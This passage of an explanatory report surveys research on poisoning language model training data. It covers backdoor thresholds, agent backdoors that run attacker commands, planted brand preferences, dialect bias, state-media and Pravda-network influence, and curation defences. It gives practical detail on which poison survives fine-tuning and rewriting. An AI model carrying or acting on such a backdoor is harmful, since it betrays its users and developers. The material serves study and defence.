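Research since then mostly supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, acting as an agent that uses software tools, to make a hidden tool call. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when the dataset was so small that 750 would have been almost half of it. Success became common at about 1,000. Near that boundary, it depended on the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples.

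*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports much smaller numbers for adapters, which are small add-ons that developers train without changing the main model. A 7-billion-parameter model needed 15 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 23. The larger model had only three runs at its threshold, but the result fits the idea that larger models learn a backdoor from fewer examples.

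The amount of clean data can still matter, though. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the effect depended on the size of the training set as well as the poisoned share. With 100,000 clean examples and batches of 128, Qwen3-8B learned the planted behaviour from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Adding more clean data to the 500 poisoned examples weakened the effect once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned example. Souly and colleagues saw no such weakening in pretraining, where most batches presumably contained no poison. It isn't clear why the results differ.

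*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* is the most direct challenge to the figure of 250. Its researchers planted a backdoor that makes an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never ran the command at any of three sizes from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 2,500, at most 1.4% of prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. With 50,000, one model reached 20.8%. Each result came from a single run. The researchers tested the agents after fine-tuning and further training, so the backdoor may have failed to form, or may have formed and then faded.

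Implanting a false belief also seems to take more text than implanting a simple backdoor. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that implanting a false fact through fine-tuning typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and that less plausible facts took more.

If the attacker just wants to make the model worse at everything, the share matters after all. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on different poisoning rates and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It approximately followed a power law:

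Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoning rate, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The researchers prove that a should normally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the poisoning rate, so halving the rate would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. They suggest rare examples with unusually large influence may explain this. Whatever the exponent, a lower poisoning rate means less damage, so a larger dataset offers protection against this kind of attack.

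### Combining the two estimates

Graf and colleagues combine their inclusion probability with the figure of 250 documents and conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages. This range allows for a lower inclusion probability than they measured. The estimate treats a comment as equivalent to one of the documents in the backdoor experiments, but those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is only about 50 tokens.

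If the attack's success depends on the total amount of poisoned text, matching 250 documents would take about 8,400 comments, and the attacker would need roughly 210,000 pages known to carry comments rather than 6,300. If it depends more on the number of separate times the trigger appears in training, short comments might work nearly as well as long documents. Nobody seems to have tested this. The text surrounding a comment may be less of an obstacle, since the poisoned documents in the backdoor experiments also began with ordinary text.

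HALFLIFE's 0.13% is also for fluent questions and answers, and a moderator would be more likely to remove a comment full of random characters. Such a comment would also be unlikely to survive if the developer had a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, as some developers now do. When Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, a claim that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of pages, but gibberish paired with a trigger survived in only 1.2%.

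This is why they tested brand preferences rather than gibberish when they trained models on the planted text. For each of three pairs of companies, such as Citroen and Renault, they wrote short questions and answers favouring one company. They mixed 40 of these into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, presumably repeating them many times to reach a chosen share of the data. They then measured how often the model rated a statement favouring that company as more likely than the same statement with the names swapped.

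Without poison, the largest model preferred the chosen company 52.5% of the time. A poisoning rate of 0.1% raised this to 71.5%, and a rate of 0.001% raised it to 63.7%.

These results also suggest that the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share of the training data. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a poisoning rate of 0.01% gave the smallest model about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted its preference by 9.5 points. A rate of 0.001% gave a model with 709 million parameters about 280,000 poisoned tokens and shifted its preference by 11.1 points, even though it had trained on 11 times as much data.

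By the same arithmetic, a brand campaign that made up 0.001% of the largest model's data would need about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. Getting that many into the training data would take about 260,000 pages known to carry comments. The 19-point shift would take about a million included comments and 26 million pages. So 6,300 pages is a plausible minimum for a backdoor, which nobody has planted this way, but far too few for the tested attack on opinions.

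An attacker with their own websites could publish whole documents, which would be much closer to the experiments of Souly and colleagues. HALFLIFE's figure for comments doesn't apply to that case. The crawler would have to find the sites, and the attacker's own text, rather than somebody else's page, would have to pass the filters.

### What survives later training

Most people use a model only after fine-tuning, so planted text matters much less if later training removes its effect. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean safety and chat examples, then measured the preference again. The table shows the increase in that preference over an unpoisoned model, in percentage points, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The planted text looked like a chat transcript in one version and was plain text without speaker labels in the other.

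| Model size | Transcript, before fine-tuning | Transcript, after | Plain text, before fine-tuning | Plain text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 17.7 | 9.0 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 7.7 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 19.6 | 2.0 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 17.4 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 18.2 | −0.3 |

In the largest model, the 19-point shift fell to 2.6 points. The plain version, which looks most like a real comment, had no measurable effect. With three pairs of companies and 20 test questions for each, differences of one or two points may well be due to chance.

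Earlier research had found poison more durable. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on example answers and trained them further on preference data. Three of their four attacks survived: producing gibberish after a trigger, revealing the text of a prompt after a trigger, and preferring certain products or false facts without any trigger. Safety training removed the fourth, which was meant to make the model answer harmful requests, although the trigger still often made the answers incoherent.

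The gibberish attack clearly survived at 0.001%, or about a million tokens, but did not clearly work at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. The 420,000 tokens in 250 documents fall between these amounts, so the studies' results are roughly consistent on how much poison this backdoor needs. They also suggest that a gibberish backdoor planted with 250 documents, or a few times that many, could survive ordinary fine-tuning, though Souly and colleagues did not test this.

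They did test the switch to German, which proved fragile. Continuing Pythia's pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the switch, and further training on examples of German questions answered in English nearly eliminated it. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But these examples taught the model nearly the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would be unlikely to use them.

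*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* provides the strongest evidence that poisoning can persist through later training. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then gave each model clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The most effective trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain. With this trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and in 50.9% of individual attempts. It never did so on a standard set of prompts without the trigger, and it performed normally on tests of its abilities. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the two attack rates were 10.5% and 1.8%.

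How the attacker writes the poison probably explains part of the difference between these results. The same researchers compared documents that stated the backdoor as a rule, as technical documentation might, with sample conversations in which an agent followed it. With the ordinary trigger, the stated rule reached 92.7% and the sample conversations 3.2%. They argue that a model learns a pattern of reply from conversations, which later chat training overwrites, but learns a stated rule as a fact it can apply in new settings. The questions and answers about car brands were closer to sample conversations. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) also concludes that how attackers train a backdoor can affect whether it survives.

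Another likely factor is whether later training contradicts the planted behaviour. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it works against a backdoor that makes the model comply with them. Clean training data rarely if ever contains the trigger that makes a model produce gibberish, and training an agent to run commands doesn't discourage it from running a planted one. This factor explains the brand results less well, because ordinary chat examples presumably contain little about whether Citroen is better than Renault.

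The amount and variety of poison also differed. At a rate of 0.1%, the agent experiments used about 500,000 different documents on 10,000 topics, while the brand experiments used 40 short texts for each pair of companies. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also used 40 examples for each pair of products or facts, and the preferences they planted survived. They tested 100 pairs and used different fine-tuning data, and either might explain the disagreement. It is therefore still unclear whether a planted opinion can survive the training of a modern chatbot.

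The agent backdoor became stronger as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but the brand preference faded faster in larger models. Both sets of models are far smaller than the ones companies sell, so it would be risky to assume that either trend continues at that scale.

Clean training can even strengthen a planted behaviour. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that reinforcement learning revived a nearly dormant behaviour when that behaviour helped the model earn rewards. However, they had planted it during fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

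Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones remain in the finished model. This would measure how well backdoors persist at full scale, with the developer's real data and later training, under conditions that outside researchers can't afford to reproduce.

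## Systematic bias: how to tell an attack from ordinary skew

A developer who finds a backdoor's trigger can be fairly sure somebody planted it. A model that consistently favours one company, or answers one group of people more rudely, is harder to explain, because honest data can produce the same behaviour. Researchers can usually measure such a bias from the model's answers, but to find the cause they mostly need evidence about the accounts and websites that supplied the data.

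### Measuring a bias

For one kind of content, let b be the systematic bias (the average error in individual labels), s the spread (standard deviation) of the errors around that average, and n the number of labels. If the labels are otherwise independent, the expected squared error of their average is:

b² + s²/n

Collecting more labels reduces the variance term s²/n but not the squared bias b². Suppose raters score answers on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and they score answers in one dialect 0.3 points too low on average. With 25 ratings, the typical random error in the average is also 0.3 points. With 2,500 ratings, the random error falls to 0.03 points, but the bias is still 0.3 points.

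An overall average can hide systematic bias. If raters score one dialect 0.3 points too low and an equally common one 0.3 points too high, the errors cancel and the average bias across the dataset is zero.

Calculating b also requires a correct answer to compare against, and political questions often don't have one. Researchers therefore tend to change one feature of a prompt and keep the rest the same. They might write a request in two dialects, ask a question in two languages, or swap two company names, as in the brand-preference experiment with planted comments. A difference in the answers shows that the model responds to that feature, but it doesn't show which answer is right or how the difference arose.

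### Bias against speakers of a dialect

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) tried to make African American Vernacular English (AAVE) a trigger for toxic answers. They had ChatGPT write prompts in AAVE, paired with toxic answers that matched ten stereotypes of Black Americans. They mixed up to 200 of these pairs into ordinary fine-tuning data for two small Llama models. They then gave each model the same requests in AAVE and in standard American English, and scored the toxicity of the answers with an automatic classifier.

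| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1B model, AAVE | 1B model, standard | 3B model, AAVE | 3B model, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | about 4,000 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 40 | about 4,000 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 | about 4,000 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

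The experiment by Abbas and colleagues shows that a couple of hundred poisoned examples can sometimes create a large gap between dialects. Its results don't support either of their broader conclusions well: that even minimal poisoning significantly increases toxicity for AAVE, and that larger models are more susceptible. Four of the six poisoned versions of the larger model gave less toxic answers to AAVE than the clean version did. With 200 poisoned examples, using more clean data cut the larger model's score from 35.1 to 2.4 but raised the smaller model's from 23.8 to 66.1.

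The clean models are more useful for telling an attack from ordinary skew. Before poisoning, the larger model scored 5.3 for AAVE and 0.8 for standard English, a wider gap than in four of its six poisoned versions. An auditor with only the finished models would have had more reason to suspect the clean one than any of those four.

Abbas and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to look for the ten stereotypes in the answers to AAVE prompts. It found them in 72% of the larger Llama model's answers at the highest poisoning rate. But for another model, Qwen, the share stayed between 32% and 42% whether the data contained 4 poisoned examples or 200, so some of what GPT-4o found probably had little to do with the poison.

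### False claims about medicine

Medical claims are easier to audit because many have a known right answer. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US health agency AHRQ's PSNet site, describes how Alber and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset. The team, which included the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann of the New York hospital system NYU Langone, published the experiment in *Nature Medicine* in early 2025.

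The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the false information made up 0.001% of the data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. Benchmarks can easily miss this kind of damage because few of their questions involve the planted claims. Another review, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, concludes that benchmark scores can't be the main evidence that a medical model is safe.

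Alber and colleagues also built a check that uses biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. Its F1 score, which combines that rate with the share of flags that were correct, was 85.7%, implying that about one flag in five was a false alarm. The check doesn't depend on how a falsehood got into the model, so it should catch honest mistakes as well as planted ones. But it needs a reliable database of accepted facts, so it can't settle matters of opinion, such as which of two car makers is better.

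This experiment did change a model's training, but the researchers placed the false text in the dataset themselves. To make up 0.001% of a mixture the size of Olmo 3's, an attacker would have to get about 59 million tokens past the filters, or some 90,000 articles of 650 tokens each.

### A viewpoint that comes with a language

The strongest evidence that organised messaging has already affected commercial models concerns Chinese state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared about 730,000 articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, shared long passages with those articles, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents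 that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%.

Developers of commercial models keep their datasets private, so Waight and colleagues used a memorisation test. They took 20-word phrases distinctive of state media and gave several models the first ten words of each. The models supplied the rest between 3% and 10% of the time, which suggests that their training data included those phrases.

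The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model, on scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. State-controlled articles that didn't follow a script had a weaker effect. Random Chinese web text also made the model somewhat more favourable, so part of the shift comes from training on Chinese text in general.

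Commercial models showed the expected pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which language each question was asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese question about half the time. Across 37 countries, models asked in the local language also tended to favour a country's government more where its press was less free.

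Outsiders cannot confirm the cause by retraining a commercial model with state media removed from its data, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies has other possible explanations. But the memorised phrases and the Llama experiment make state media in the training data the most likely explanation. The researchers believe the influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional". The Chinese government deliberately coordinated the articles, but apparently to persuade readers, which makes them propaganda rather than data poisoning, though a slanted answer is just as bad for the user in either case.

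### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition of Wikipedia. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how these administrators introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and how they reverted the edits of people who objected, or blocked or banned them. Between 2017 and 2020, the edition described Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist regime ran during the Second World War, as a "collection and labor camp". It gave deniers' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians'.

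The way the administrators used their powers and accounts was stronger evidence of coordination than the slant, which wasn't proof on its own. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) quotes an editor who said the group's leader had an "army of socks" ("socks" is Wikipedia slang for Sybil accounts). The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's 2021 assessment, which concluded that the group seemed to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". Many of them may well have believed what they wrote, but sincere belief doesn't rule out coordination.

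Kharazian and colleagues interviewed members of the Croatian and Serbian communities and conclude that three conditions together made the capture of the Croatian edition possible: it was a valuable target, its early leadership was hard for newcomers to join, and its members preferred personal relationships to formal rules. A shortage of editors doesn't fully explain the capture. The Bosnian edition had an average of 44 active editors a month from 2016, compared with 181 for the Croatian edition and 318 for the Serbian one, but only the Croatian edition was completely taken over.

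This is evidence only that the source changed. A model trained on Croatian Wikipedia during those years would have learned from the altered articles, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. Its operators mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. Its report, archived in the AI Incident Database, cites the American Sunlight Project's estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The project warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic now known as LLM grooming.

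In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and included in its count some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. From Britain and Switzerland, they ran 13 prompts repeatedly on four chatbots. Of 416 answers, 5% supported the disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site.

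Later audits also produced very different figures. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims and 52% directly refuted them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

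| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | A mixture of widely debunked and obscure claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Contested topics that mainstream media barely cover | 70–71% |

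Much of the variation probably comes from which questions each audit asked and what it counted as repeating a claim. GDI looked for the topics on which chatbots were likely to do worst, so its 70% is a poor guide to what an ordinary user will see. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, attribute the high earlier figures mainly to small audits. They used an automated system that can test far more questions and found that leading chatbots were much less likely to repeat Kremlin propaganda than earlier work suggested. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

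Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts, but almost all the citations they found came from narrow ones. A deliberate campaign would also do best where nobody else had written anything, which weakens this argument. A data void helps explain why a chatbot relies on a false page, but not why someone wrote the page. A propagandist can even create the void by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has had a chance to check. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how a false story can spread through fringe websites until chatbots pick it up.

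Most of this evidence concerns chatbots that read false pages while answering. A citation to a Pravda site shows that the chatbot found the page in a search, but not whether the page was in its training data. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These shares didn't rise before the vote, and the researchers mainly attribute the citations to how the assistants find sources. Ordinary skew could explain much of the language gap, since a search in Russian will find more Russian state media.

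The network could still have affected training. If its articles average 650 tokens, 3.6 million of them would contain about 2.3 billion tokens, or 0.04% of a training mixture the size of Olmo 3's. That is 40 times the rate in the medical experiment. Deduplication and language filters would remove a large part of this text, because the sites copy so much and publish in so many languages, but nobody seems to have measured how much remains. A better test would be to repeat the questions with web search turned off, then check whether the model could complete distinctive sentences from the network, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media.

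### The r/poison community

Some people now openly say they want to damage future models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that hopes to make chatbots less useful by feeding them false or corrupted material. One of its meeting places is r/poison, a Reddit community that started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

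Its best-known success came after members posted an absurd story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. For a while, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary presented this as fact. AdNews treats it as an example of a model absorbing the story, but the summary may just have repeated a search result, and nothing in the AdNews account suggests that DuckDuckGo or its suppliers had trained a model on the posts.

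The community is coordinated and states its intent, but there is no evidence so far that it has changed a model's training. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action because the content was "clearly satire". Developers train on Reddit threads, including the academic ones in Olmo 3's data, so the posts could still end up in a training set. Posts as silly as this one would probably do little harm. Plausible falsehoods on subjects that few people discuss seem riskier.

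### Skew that needs no adversary

Honest raters can produce a biased dataset because of who they are. Suppose 70% of people in one region prefer answer A to a political question, and 40% of people in another region do. If four-fifths of the raters come from the first region, 64% of the ratings will favour A. If four-fifths come from the second, 46% will. The developer's choice of where to recruit therefore determines which answer gets the majority, and hiring more raters in the same proportions won't correct the skew.

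Annotators' labels depend on their knowledge as well as their opinions. Unfamiliar language seems to have confused annotators of the pro-Brexit texts, and similarly, a person who doesn't know a dialect may read a friendly joke as an insult.

Instructions can bias all the raters at once. If a developer asks raters to choose the more balanced answer, they will tend to reward one that presents two sides, even where the evidence supports only one. If the developer tells them to label any post with a certain word as abusive, they will mislabel posts from communities that use the word affectionately. The raters will agree with one another, so the labels will look reliable.

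A few volunteers can shape how a whole language's web text presents a subject. The Bosnian Wikipedia's 44 active editors maintain about 90,000 articles. Kharazian and colleagues cite a comparison of Wikipedia articles about the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, which found that different language editions gave distinct accounts. A multilingual model can learn these differences even if no one tried to influence it.

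### When raters from one region agree

Suppose 30 raters from one country choose the answer more favourable to its government 85% of the time, compared with 50% for other raters. This is weak evidence that the government organised them, because people who grew up with the same schools and news often share political views.

Systematic bias is weak evidence of an attack when honest groups often show it too. Suppose a developer starts with a 1% suspicion that a group of annotators is coordinated, and expects to see systematic bias in 95% of coordinated groups and 80% of honest ones. Seeing the bias raises the suspicion only to 1.2%. The developer then finds that the accounts share payment details, which they would expect in 60% of coordinated groups but 2% of honest ones. If the two clues are independent within each type of group, the suspicion rises to about 26%. These percentages are invented,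 but they show why a developer should look for evidence that honest groups rarely produce.

Very close agreement between raters doesn't prove an attack either. If each rater independently chose the favourable answer 85% of the time, any two would agree on 74.5% of the items (0.85² + 0.15²), so 98% agreement would look suspicious. But two sincere partisans who always favoured the government would agree on every item. Shared mistakes on factual questions unrelated to politics are better evidence, because political loyalty doesn't explain them.

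| Sign of coordination | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Accounts open together, or change their ratings on the same day | A recruiter hired a batch of people, the instructions changed, or a news event shifted opinion |
| Accounts make the same unusual mistakes on unrelated questions | The raters used the same chatbot or misread the same instruction |
| Accounts share payment details, devices or networks | The raters live together or work in the same office |
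| Careful raters all favour one obscure product or claim | The raters know something about it that others don't |

Several of these signs together are much stronger evidence than any one of them. A shared nationality, an unpopular opinion or frequent disagreement with the majority shouldn't count as evidence of coordination. Ratings that a government would welcome shouldn't count either, since many sincere opinions suit some government.

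The developer can also recruit new raters from the same country through a different supplier and give them the same items. If the new raters favour the government about as often as the original raters did, ordinary opinion is enough to explain the pattern. If they don't, the two groups differ in some way, but the difference could be age or education rather than an attack.

A recent dispute on Wikipedia shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell an attack from ordinary skew. On 30 March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six prominent editors of the Serbian edition from all its projects. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) report in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* that outside media mostly described the six as an ultra-nationalist group. But an experienced, anonymous editor told the writers that the six did not appear to be connected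 and included both supporters and opponents of the Serbian government. The foundation published no explanation. It may have had good evidence that it couldn't release, such as account records, but outsiders can't tell whether it found a coordinated group or six separate cases of misconduct.

### Whether intent matters

One view is that developers don't need to determine intent, because a biased dataset needs correcting whatever the cause. Intent can also depend on who is describing it. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that poisoning works much like companies' efforts to appear in AI answers, so "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign".

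The developers of TildeOpen, a language model for 34 European languages, acted largely on this view. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how they blocked the Pravda network and websites under EU sanctions, but still found pro-Kremlin propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They had a program sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and removed those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, and the team didn't have to establish why anyone had written them.

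That is quick, but it must also have removed honest writing, including some by the Russian government's critics. This leaves the model with less Russian text on those subjects, which could create a new skew. Bergmanis and colleagues compared the model's language skills with those of other models, but don't appear to have tested whether the filter made its political answers more accurate.

The main argument for investigating intent is that adversaries adapt to remedies. If a dataset is biased because too many raters come from one region, recruiting elsewhere should fix it, and the raters have no reason to undo the correction. But an organised group can open accounts in the new regions, and a propagandist whose domains are on a blocklist can buy new ones or get other sites to republish the material. Waight and colleagues found that only 12% of the documents matching Chinese state media came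 from known government or news domains, so a blocklist of those domains would have missed the other 88%.

Intent also affects how a developer should treat raters. Those who sincerely hold an unusual view have done the job they were hired for, so the developer can keep their ratings while recruiting a wider range of people. The developer should discard ratings from colluders. A developer who can't tell the two groups apart may exclude a whole country, as Scale AI did with several, and lose the honest workers who best understood that country's language and politics.

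Developers therefore shouldn't wait for proof of intent before correcting a bias they can measure. But if they find linked accounts or coordinated websites, they should measure again after each correction and include subjects that showed no bias the first time, since the group responsible may have moved on to those.

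## Curating and auditing web-scale data

The obvious way to look for poison in a dataset is to read some of it. If poisoned items make up a share r of the data, the chance that a random sample of n items includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n must be about 3/r. The table applies this rule to attacks of the sizes described earlier, assuming a reader spends one minute on each item and works 2,000 hours a year.

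| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Items to read | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 poisoned problems added to 13,000 clean ones | 1.5% | about 200 | 3 hours |
| Preference data with 212 poisoned conversations | 0.5% | about 600 | 10 hours |
| Web text with a low poisoning rate | 0.001% | 300,000 | 2.5 years |
| 250 poisoned documents in a billion | 0.000025% | 12 million | 100 years |

Reading a random sample is therefore a sensible precaution for fine-tuning data but hopeless for pretraining data. Even these figures hold only if the reader recognises every poisoned example in the sample. Someone who spots only half of them needs a sample twice as large, and a reader can't detect an annotator's dishonest choice between two acceptable answers.

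Developers are more likely to find poisoned documents if they read the riskiest pages first. The counts by Graf and colleagues suggest that a little under 1% of web pages accept comments from unregistered visitors. If all 250 poisoned documents were in a known 1% of the dataset, a sample of 120,000 from that part would be enough. After finding one, developers could search the whole dataset for similar text and might find the others.

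### Filters and other ways to remove poison

Quality filters remove a lot of poison incidentally, because they discard so much data overall. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, the Olmo 3 filters rejected more than nine-tenths of the pages that reached them, whether or not the comments were planted. An attacker has to plant about 18 times as many comments to make up for the loss. Deduplication hinders only attackers who reuse the same text.

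Most methods for finding poison depend on it looking unusual. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reviews several in the guide mentioned earlier. One early method, developed for spam filters, adds each item to the training data in turn and rejects it if the model becomes less accurate. On a web-scale dataset, this method would need billions of training runs and would still miss a targeted attack that barely affects overall accuracy. Other methods look for outliers or clusters, but an attacker who knows which features they examine can try to make the poison look ordinary.

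NIST also describes how researchers defeated ten methods of detecting altered inputs, and later 13 other defences, with attacks tailored to them. Those defences were designed to stop evasion, but poison detectors probably need the same kind of test. For example, Dey and Islam's audit of picture labels worked well until they simulated an attacker who knew how it operated.

A developer can also limit the damage without finding the poison by splitting the data into 100 parts, training a separate model on each, and having the models vote on every answer. Each poisoned document then affects only one model. If corrupting each model still took about 250 poisoned documents, and the attacker's documents were spread evenly, the attacker would need roughly 25,000. NIST includes voting among several models in its list of defences. Voting suits classifiers better than chatbots, because a chatbot trained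 on a hundredth of the data would be much worse, and long answers are hard to combine by voting.

The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other security agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" the poison. Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean data gave almost no protection against simple backdoors. The advice is sounder for attacks meant to make a model worse at everything, where the poisoning rate matters more.

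### Comments and earlier copies of a page

Graf and colleagues suggest several defences against planted comments but didn't test them. The text extraction program could remove comments, or filter them more strictly than the rest of the page. Developers could give less weight to pages where unregistered visitors can post. They could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat the page as riskier if new comments had appeared.

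Removing comments looks like the best trade-off, since only 3.4% of pages had any. But the program has to recognise comment sections, which websites build in many different ways. On a forum, the users' posts are the main text, so removing everything that visitors wrote would discard much of the question-and-answer material that developers want. An attacker who expected this defence could post on forums or set up a website instead.

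Comparing copies could also reveal a site whose content changed completely after somebody bought its expired domain. However, about 41% of the pages in the 2022 crawl described earlier were at new addresses, so they had no earlier copy. Legitimate pages can also change completely, as a news site's front page does every day. And if an attacker plants a comment early and leaves it alone, later crawls will show no change.

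### Agreement between independent sources

NSA considers crawled web data riskier than Wikipedia or a curated list of pictures, because crawled data has no trusted editors and no original version to hash. The agency recommends relying on agreement between sources. For example, a developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which an attacker would then have to control.

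The same rule would do less to stop claims planted in comments. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, about 4% of planted comments reached the final dataset. If the developer required a claim to appear on five sites, an attacker would need to comment on only about 130 pages, each on a different site.

The sites also have to be independent, which is hard to establish by counting domains, since the Pravda network alone has 150. The developer has to count the sources before deduplication, which may reduce five matching pages to one.

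This rule would also delete a lot of honest material. An original photograph, a local news report or an article in a small language may appear on only one site, while a popular falsehood appears on thousands. Lack of agreement is therefore probably a better reason to check a claim than to delete it. For example, if a new claim about a medicine appears only in comments, it would be worth checking.

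### Rewriting pages with a language model

Having a language model rewrite each page works well against crude poison. In the test by Graf and colleagues described earlier, rewriting removed nearly all the gibberish and most text designed to make a model repeat its instructions, but only about a third of the planted brand claims. To judge by this test, an attacker would need to plant about 80 times as many gibberish documents to make up for the loss, but only about one and a half times as many brand claims.

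The difference isn't surprising, because a rewriting model is supposed to preserve a page's meaning, and a fluent false claim has a clear meaning. An attacker who knew about the rewriting could replace gibberish with ordinary prose. The plainly stated rules that worked best in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* seem likely to survive rewriting, though nobody appears to have tested this.

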